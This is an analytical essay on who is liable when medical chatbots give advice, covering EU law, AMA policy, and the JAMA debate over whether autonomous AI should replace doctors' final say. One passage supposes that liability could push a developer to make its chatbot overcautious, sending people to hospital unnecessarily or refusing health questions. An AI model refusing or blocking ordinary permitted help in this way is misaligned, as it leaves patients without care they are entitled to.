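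It also isn't obvious which chatbots count as high-risk. Dennstädt and colleagues classify patient triage algorithms as high-risk, but they put chatbots that give general health information, and symptom checkers on hospital websites, in a lower category that requires little more than telling people they're dealing with AI. Yet a chatbot that tells someone with a headache to stay in bed is doing triage, even if the website calls it a symptom checker.

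A separate EU law on product liability will probably matter more to an injured patient, and sooner. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they don't have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. According to Cognizant, companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers under this law.

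### What US doctors are asking for

The American Medical Association (AMA) has spent the autumn of 2026 trying to move liability away from doctors. Its first step was the October framework for agentic AI, which Kallur covers in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under that principle, a doctor who can't change the queue would be less accountable than the clinic that set it up.

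A second framework followed on 29 October (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA presented it as a call for clear accountability that would protect patients and support responsible innovation. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses require a hospital or practice that buys a tool to cover the vendor's losses if somebody sues.

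On 9 November, the association's House of Delegates adopted a policy on liability. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its recommendation. Under the policy, if a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and to publish their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals and others that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the errors it causes. At the same meeting, the association adopted the position that AI can't hold a physician's licence, according to the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

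The rule on required tools is the easiest to support, because it puts responsibility on whoever chose to require them. The other two could cause problems. The AMA wants to protect doctors who use a product as intended, but a vendor can write instructions that tell doctors to verify every output. A doctor who misses an error then arguably hasn't used the product as intended and could lose the protection.

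Legal protection for doctors who reject a chatbot's advice could also leave a harmed patient with nobody to sue. If a clinic's chatbot correctly drafts "go to the emergency department now" and the doctor changes it to rest and a GP appointment, the patient has no claim against the developer, because the product wasn't defective, and the law could shield the doctor. A narrower law would avoid this by preventing a patient from using the disagreement alone as proof of negligence, while leaving doctors liable for advice that no reasonable doctor would give. The policy is a lobbying position, so its effect would depend on the wording of any bill.

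On 12 November, the boards and the AMA released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI in medicine. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce among the priorities. These priorities are broader than the boards' 2024 guidance, which emphasises the individual physician, but they don't change anyone's legal duties.

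### What developers, hospitals and patients want

Developers can reasonably object to carrying all the risk. They can't examine the patient, and they don't control what a doctor types or how long a clinic leaves a draft in the queue. One fault can also affect thousands of people before anybody notices. If every missed emergency led to a large payout, a company would probably make its chatbot more cautious, so that it sent more people to hospital unnecessarily, or stop it from answering health questions.

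But the developer can fix the fault and spread the cost of insurance over millions of users. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama ruling points the other way, so the law isn't settled.

Monitoring AI performance is expensive, and hospitals and device makers would each prefer that someone else do it. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to take it on, because it's hard to find flaws in a system they can't see into. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring rules that ignore a product's risk.

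Patients want compensation, but they also want to know when AI is involved. On 29 October 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would speed up the adoption of medical AI and pay for its use. The advocacy group Stand for Health Freedom (2026) responded in *The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework* that patients should have a right to be told when AI materially influences their diagnosis or treatment. It also wants patients to be able to refuse autonomous AI care without losing coverage, and to see a human instead. The right to refuse would do little for a patient who has to wait three months to see a human.

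An injured patient also needs evidence. If responsibility is unclear, the patient may have to sue the doctor, the clinic and the developer together while each blames the others. The outcome may depend on which version of the model ran and what it displayed. The EU's AI Act requires clinics to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Under the new product liability law, a patient has three years to bring a claim after learning of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Unless another rule makes the clinic keep the logs longer, it could delete them before the patient brings a claim.

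## Should doctors keep the final say if the chatbot is better?

Courts and licensing boards tend to hold doctors responsible for a chatbot's advice because doctors have the final say over it. In August 2026 an essay in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, argued that much of medicine may soon work better without a doctor's final say. Ezekiel Emanuel, a University of Pennsylvania bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser, co-wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the university, and the technology investors and entrepreneurs Neal and Vinod Khosla.

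### The argument and its evidence

The essay's case for autonomous AI care rests on four premises:

1. A large part of a doctor's work consists of five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing long-term diseases.
2. AI already matches or beats doctors at all five.
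3. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving fast and doctors who rely on it may lose skills.
4. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it is also better than doctors and AI together.

So a doctor who checks the AI's work on these tasks will tend to make it worse. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the four authors expect superior autonomous AI to be ready "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". They exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures, which today's robots can't perform alone.

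For the second premise, they reviewed studies published since January 2024 and added a few older ones. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) give the main figures:

| Task | What researchers measured | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Favourable ratings for drawing out the main complaint, 159 simulated consultations (AMIE) | 97% | 50% |
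| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis listed first, complex cases (o3) | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
| Choosing tests | Average cost per case (MAI-DxO) | $2,396 | $2,963 |
| Treatment | Optimal recommendations, 461 real patients (Cedars-Sinai) | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Long-term disease | Median time to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Only the last two rows of the table involve people seeking care for themselves. The insulin trial tested a voice assistant on a narrow task, with 16 patients in each group. The Cedars-Sinai study is the best evidence in the table. An AI system interviewed each patient online and recommended a treatment, then a doctor who had access to that recommendation saw the patient and made their own. The doctors' recommendations were rated worse, even though the doctors had more information than the AI. But the study didn't compare how patients fared,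 and the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations.

Only half of the third premise is well supported. AI is certainly improving, but the evidence that doctors are losing skills comes mainly from the disputed colonoscopy research.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which rests on two sources. A pooled analysis of 106 experiments found that when the AI was better than the people working with it, their involvement made the results worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. The second finding is weaker than the argument requires, because the doctors may have matched the AI rather than done worse. The proposed explanation is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override a computer's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject found it, and it is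 strongest in highly trained experts.

They also compare medicine to chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, no unaided human has beaten an unaided computer since 2005, and by 2017 computers alone were better than the best teams of humans and computers. The comparison is a useful warning that a team of doctor and chatbot may not always be better than the chatbot alone. But a chess computer has complete information about the board, while a chatbot has only the information people give it. Patients with the same disease can also want different things, whereas everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess.

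The authors acknowledge a few recent studies in which doctors still matched or beat AI, for instance in diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, and in cases with atypical features.

The forecast for 2030 seems reasonable, at least for "some" workflows. Most of the studies used models that are now old, and Utah already lets an app issue first prescriptions for acne, though doctors still check the early ones. Payment may delay the change longer than technology does. The medical reference service epocrates notes in its summary of the essay that insurers have no category for care delivered without a clinician.

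### Who stands to gain

Two of the four authors could make money if the argument succeeds. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company, and has said he founded it to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that the vast majority of essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, such as doctors who consult for the makers of the drugs they write about. He would be happy for every such article to appear with a rebuttal from someone without a conflict of interest, as long as the journal applied the rule to everyone.

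Prasad is right that this is common, but it can still be harmful. A financial interest is a good reason to check which studies the authors chose and how they described them, but it isn't evidence for or against the fourth premise. The same caution applies to the AMA, whose members earn their living from work that the essay proposes giving to software.

### Simulated patients and real ones

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected on X that the studies weren't based on real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel largely accepts this. He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical situations, which he blamed on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. Regulators want evidence before they allow autonomous AI care, but researchers can't collect that evidence without permission. Staged pilots like Utah's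 are one way to resolve this.

A reader commenting on Prasad's article makes the objection more sharply. In most of the studies, the reader argues, a human expert had already assembled the case and checked that it was consistent and true, so the doctors who tried to improve on the model had nothing to correct. In a real clinic, the record might contain a wrong diagnosis that somebody pasted in ten years ago, and finding out what is true is part of the doctor's job. This is a strong objection to the research on written cases, but a much weaker one to the Cedars-Sinai study, in which the AI got its information from the patients.

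The physician Sumant Ranji also criticises the essay, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, because most of its evidence is about processes (such as whether a patient got the recommended test) rather than outcomes (whether the patient recovered). Hospitals have learned over decades that improving a process often doesn't improve the outcome. Ranji's example is the randomised trial at Penda Health in Nairobi, where AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure.

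The general point is sound, but the Nairobi trial is weak evidence for it. The trial tested AI that advised clinicians, not AI alone, and it was too small to detect a modest benefit to patients. Ranji's standard also applies to doctors' oversight. If better diagnoses don't prove that AI gives better care, nobody has shown that a doctor's final approval gives better care either. A fair trial would randomly assign similar patients to AI advice with or without a doctor's approval, then track their health, their experience and any harm.

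### Straw men and doormen

Robert Wachter, of the University of California, San Francisco, gave the best-known reply in an online essay, "On Straw Men and Doormen". The *JAMA* essay rejects the prediction in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Wachter does concede that when AI is given a curated set of facts, it will often make better decisions than doctors, and doctors may get in the way.

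He doubted that AI could get those facts from patients by itself, and cited the Oxford trial, in which volunteers using chatbots did poorly. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered in September, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They argue that the trial tested intermediaries who read about another person's symptoms and passed them on badly, whereas a patient who really had the worst headache of their life would say so. They also point out that when actors played patients, AMIE did better than doctors at asking about past illnesses, medicines and the main complaint.

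They are right that reading about a headache is a poor substitute for having one. But in real life people often describe someone else's symptoms, such as a child's or a confused relative's. The objection also doesn't explain why so many volunteers saw a correct suggestion on the screen and then chose something else. And when AMIE interviewed real patients in Boston, its diagnoses and plans were about as good as the clinic's, though the clinic's plans were more practical and cheaper. Wachter agrees with them that AI will eventually learn to summarise messy cases accurately, but he disagrees about what follows from that, because he thinks doctors contribute much more than diagnoses and treatment choices.

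The doormen come from a business parable in which a hotel decides that its doorman's job is to open the door, replaces him with an automatic door, and finds out too late that he also called taxis, kept out troublemakers and recognised regular guests. Wachter thinks the essay gives too little attention to the equivalent parts of a doctor's work, and that patients will probably keep valuing them even as AI improves.

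Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They write that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year and prescribe unsuitable drugs to between 15% and 35% of older people who live outside institutions. They compare a doctor who supervises AI to a human driver with automatic safety features, who they say would still cause 70% more deaths than a driverless Waymo.

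These figures show that doctors' errors are a serious problem, but they don't show how often AI would have been right about the same patients. Self-driving car companies count crashes on real roads, but medicine has no equivalent count for autonomous AI care. Still, the parable doesn't justify giving doctors the final say. The hotel could install the automatic door and keep the doorman for his other work, and a clinic could keep its doctors for their other work without having them approve each diagnosis.

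John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, made a related point to Owens when he asked, "Is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" He thinks it isn't, and calls medicine an art. He also doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Most people probably wouldn't, since somebody has to attach the electrodes, take blood and restart the heart if it stops. But whoever does these things doesn't have to be the one who interprets the results.

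### If accuracy were the only reason

The *JAMA* essay disputes the usual reason for giving doctors the final say, which is that they catch mistakes. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it will mostly introduce errors. The arithmetic supports him, because only one answer in 1,000 would be wrong, and doctors who overrode just two of the correct ones would add more errors than they could fix.

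The systems in the essay's evidence are far below 99.9%. They can also be better than doctors on average but worse for a recognisable group of patients. If doctors remain better at spotting an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, a clinic can send people with palpitations to a doctor and let the chatbot advise the rest. Whichever is more accurate for that kind of case would then have the final say, and this could change as the models improve.

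Having extra information doesn't justify a veto either. If a nurse finds that the headache patient's neck is stiff, the nurse can enter this in the record for the chatbot to take into account. Accuracy therefore requires somebody who can examine the patient, often not a doctor. It requires giving doctors the final say only where their final answers are better than the chatbot's.

### A patient who reads with their fingertips

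Treatments carry different risks, and accuracy alone can't determine which risks a patient should take. The following example is invented and uses round numbers, but it shows the kind of choice that cancer specialists often discuss with patients.

A 62-year-old has had surgery for bowel cancer and needs chemotherapy to reduce the risk of it returning. The standard treatment is one drug. Adding a second saves some lives but can permanently numb the fingers.

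| Out of 100 similar patients | One drug | Two drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six years | 69 | 73 |
| Lasting numbness in the fingers | 0 | 15 |

Guidelines recommend both drugs, and so does the chatbot. This is good advice for most people, because numb fingertips are a nuisance to them and far less serious than death. But this patient has been blind since childhood, works as a Braille proofreader and reads for hours every evening.

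Whether a patient should take the second drug depends on how bad they consider lasting numbness compared with dying within six years. Only the patient can make that comparison, though a trial can measure how often each outcome occurs. For every 100 patients, the second drug prevents four deaths within six years and causes 15 cases of lasting numbness. If a death counts as a loss of 1 and numbness as a loss of n, the drug does more harm than good when 15n is greater than 4. Someone who considers numbness more than about 27% as bad as dying within six years should therefore refuse it.

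The essay's fourth task is to prescribe "guideline-concordant" treatment. On a test of that task, a system gets full marks for recommending two drugs to this patient, but could lose marks for recommending only one after asking about Braille. So a chatbot could clearly outperform doctors on this task while giving some patients advice they would reject if they understood it.

This doesn't mean a doctor should decide. A chatbot can ask what the patient uses their hands for, a question a busy doctor may not ask. Whyte has said patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs" (TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*). That describes someone's family doctor of twenty years, but not a doctor who has ten minutes and has never met the patient. Doctors can also let their own values replace the patient's, for instance by assuming anyone would accept numb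 fingers for a better chance of survival.

The patient has the final say over n, but may need another person's help to work out what it is. Frightened people often find it hard to imagine living with a disability, and this patient may not know that audiobooks could replace some of the reading. They may also be depressed, or want to please a relative. A good clinician would notice this, and might suggest starting with both drugs and stopping the second if the tingling doesn't fade between doses. That reduces the risk, although numbness can get worse for a while after treatment stops.

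Prasad asks how much of this work needs a specialist. He guesses that an oncologist spends perhaps 5% of the week on long conversations about the end of life, and says that a palliative care doctor, an oncology nurse or even a medical student could provide much of the comfort. By contrast, DeCamp (2025), in *Ethics and AI in Healthcare*, quotes the ethicist Sulmasy: "There is no app for ethics." Both can be right, because neither an app nor an oncologist can choose what a dying person should value.

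Adult patients have the final say on refusing a treatment, but they can't order a clinic to supply one that is useless or dangerous. If this patient had asked for a third drug that would only add side effects, somebody would have had to refuse. A doctor should make that decision in hard cases, but a pharmacist or a fixed rule is enough in simple ones.

### Somebody to answer for the decision

The strongest case for keeping doctors in charge is a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman, which UVA Research News describes in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Rodman, one of the senior researchers on the o1 study, helped produce some of the best evidence that AI can diagnose better than doctors, so the case doesn't rest on doctors knowing more.

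Parsons and Rodman separate diagnosis from management, the choice of tests, treatments and follow-up for a particular person. Trials and guidelines describe the people who took part in the research, but many patients have other diseases, difficult circumstances or different goals. For them, the "technically correct answer" is often wrong, and someone has to take responsibility for departing from it. They argue that someone who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system "with nothing to lose". A doctor who expects to see the patient again will also consider which choice would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

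In the chemotherapy example, a doctor who agrees to leave out the second drug may have to face the patient or the patient's family if the cancer returns. That could make the doctor check more carefully that the patient understood the choice, but it could also make the doctor press for both drugs, because following a guideline is unlikely to get the doctor into trouble. Having something to lose improves the doctor's decision only if the doctor stands to lose the same things as the patient, who always has more at stake.

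Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out, a condition many clinics would fail. A doctor who approves 200 drafts a day does very little reasoning about each one. By this standard, a doctor whose final say is purely formal can be blamed for a decision without having taken responsibility for it. Wachter raises the same worry in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), quoting the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello. She asked whether it is fair to make a doctor the human in the loop when the AI was right the last 20 times and the doctor has learned to trust it.

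Accountability also doesn't have to belong to a doctor. A company can pay compensation, lose a licence and fix a fault for every future patient. The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, has written a model bill for states to license companies to provide care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without supervision of each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that, under the bill, a "provider–patient relationship exists" when such a service treats someone who relies on it. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one when its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

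That standard is sensible, but the bill's 90-day deadline is not. If the state fails to decide in that time, the company automatically receives a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions of the bill in 2026, but neither passed one. The Food and Drug Administration has suggested a milder approach in a discussion paper, assessing AI-enabled medical devices roughly as authorities assess doctors.

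A company can't sit down with the Braille reader's family and explain why the patient had only one drug. A person who took part in the decision should do that. For a serious choice like chemotherapy, this will usually be a doctor. For a repeat prescription of allergy tablets, a patient probably needs only a phone number that a competent person answers and a company that pays for its mistakes.

### Trust

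In survey data that the American College of Physicians (ACP) cites, nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with the idea of their own doctor relying on AI (Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026)). Emanuel, too, thinks people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". Distrust can affect patients' health, because patients who don't trust a service may hide facts from it or ignore its recommendations.

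But the survey question was about a doctor who uses AI, the arrangement medical associations prefer, so the answers can't show that patients would feel comfortable if a doctor had the final say. People's behaviour also differs from their answers, since tens of millions ask chatbots health questions every day. Patients can also misplace their trust, because a doctor's signature on a draft is reassuring even when the doctor barely read it.

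Patients who want a doctor to decide with them should be able to have one, if there are enough doctors. It is also reasonable to prefer getting an answer at midnight from a well-tested chatbot. Trust is therefore a good reason to give patients a choice and tell them who checked the advice, but not to make every patient wait for a doctor's approval.

### The power to stop the system

Emanuel and his critics agree that hospitals will still need skilled doctors if a power cut or a cyberattack takes the computers offline. In 2024, the ACP also called for doctors to remain able to make decisions on their own in case AI becomes unavailable (Medical Xpress (2024)).

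A system that keeps running but gives slightly worse advice after an update is more dangerous than one that stops working, because everyone notices an outage. Someone has to monitor the system to find the fault and be able to shut it down, but neither requires a doctor to have the final say over each patient.

The person who can switch the chatbot off needn't always be a doctor. An engineer can tell that it has started cutting its answers short, and a regulator can act on a series of incident reports. But it takes clinical knowledge to recognise that a plausible change in headache advice is dangerous, and someone has to treat the patients while the system is off. Doctors therefore have a stronger claim to this power than to the final say over ordinary cases.

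Individual patients also need a way to stop the system by asking for a human. A nurse may be able to handle most of these requests.

### Which of the profession's responsibilities would survive?

The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, a health technology non-profit, released a framework with five "enduring" responsibilities for doctors, none of which requires them to approve every answer from a chatbot. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) states that the aim isn't to preserve every task doctors perform today.

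The framework assumes that doctors will keep a special role. The table shows what would be left of each responsibility if AI were better at all five cognitive tasks.

| Responsibility | What it includes | If AI is better at the cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve trust through human connection | Empathy, communication and decisions shared with the patient | Survives, but nurses and others can do much of it |
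| Demonstrate and promote clinical judgement | Weighing evidence, uncertainty and risks, and fitting decisions to the patient's goals | The weighing of evidence largely moves to AI. Helping patients choose between risks survives |
| Lead the evolution of medical practice | Deciding which work stays with doctors and which goes to other staff, patients or technology | Survives as a contribution, but doctors shouldn't be the only judges |
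| Steward the responsible use of technology | Evaluating tools, finding unintended harm, and stepping in when a tool fails a patient | Survives almost whole, if doctors get the data and the authority |
| Advance the profession | Training new doctors and preserving independent expertise | Survives, mostly to supply auditors and a backup |

If chatbots are better than doctors, the case for giving doctors the final say weakens most on clinical judgement. The AMA writes that patients will continue to rely on doctors for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability" that technology alone can't provide. But the best models are already good at synthesis, which means combining scattered findings into one explanation. If they also learn to do it with real patients, the AMA will be right only about accountability and part of discernment.

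The third responsibility creates a conflict of interest for doctors. They know better than anyone where a new system could hurt people, but they also have a stake in which work remains theirs. AMA's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, which accompanies the framework, assigns patients to define which outcomes matter and doctors to lead the design of care. That division is reasonable if patients can also say they would prefer a faster service without a doctor. The AMA calls the framework an initial direction and leaves the detailed rules for later (AMA's *Defining the physician’s role in the digital and AI era of medicine*). The AMA's October framework for agentic AI goes further by allowing a system more authority when evidence supports it.

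The ACP is stricter. It represents specialists in internal medicine, and ACP (2026) reports 163,000 members. It published a position paper on AI ethics at the end of August, but its governing board had approved the text in April, so the paper isn't a reply to the *JAMA* essay. epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) sets out its four positions:

- AI must support the relationship between patient and doctor, not weaken it.
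- Doctors and trainees must recommit to the skills of caring for people, and learn new ones for using AI.
- AI must respect and promote doctors' independent judgement, and not replace it.
- Doctors must work with clinics and hospitals to find and reduce bias in algorithms.

The paper adds that autonomous AI should be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always able to bring in a clinician. Its reasons are that AI can't be accountable to patients, appreciate what they value over time, or form a therapeutic relationship with them.

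Its first, second and fourth positions would need little change if AI became better than doctors. A chatbot that diagnoses very well can still serve some groups of patients badly, and people will still need care from other people. Chatbots would also still have to refer patients to a clinician when they need an examination or want to talk to a person.

The third position and the limit on autonomy are harder to defend permanently. If AI alone gave better advice on difficult diagnoses, a rule that kept it to simple ones would deny that advice to the patients who would benefit most. The limit is a wise starting point, because mistakes in simple cases do less damage while doctors learn how a system fails, but it would need to loosen as good evidence from real patients accumulated. Independent judgement would still be valuable in doctors who audit the system or take over when it stops, but a doctor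 who used that judgement to overrule a better diagnosis would be putting the profession's independence ahead of the patient.
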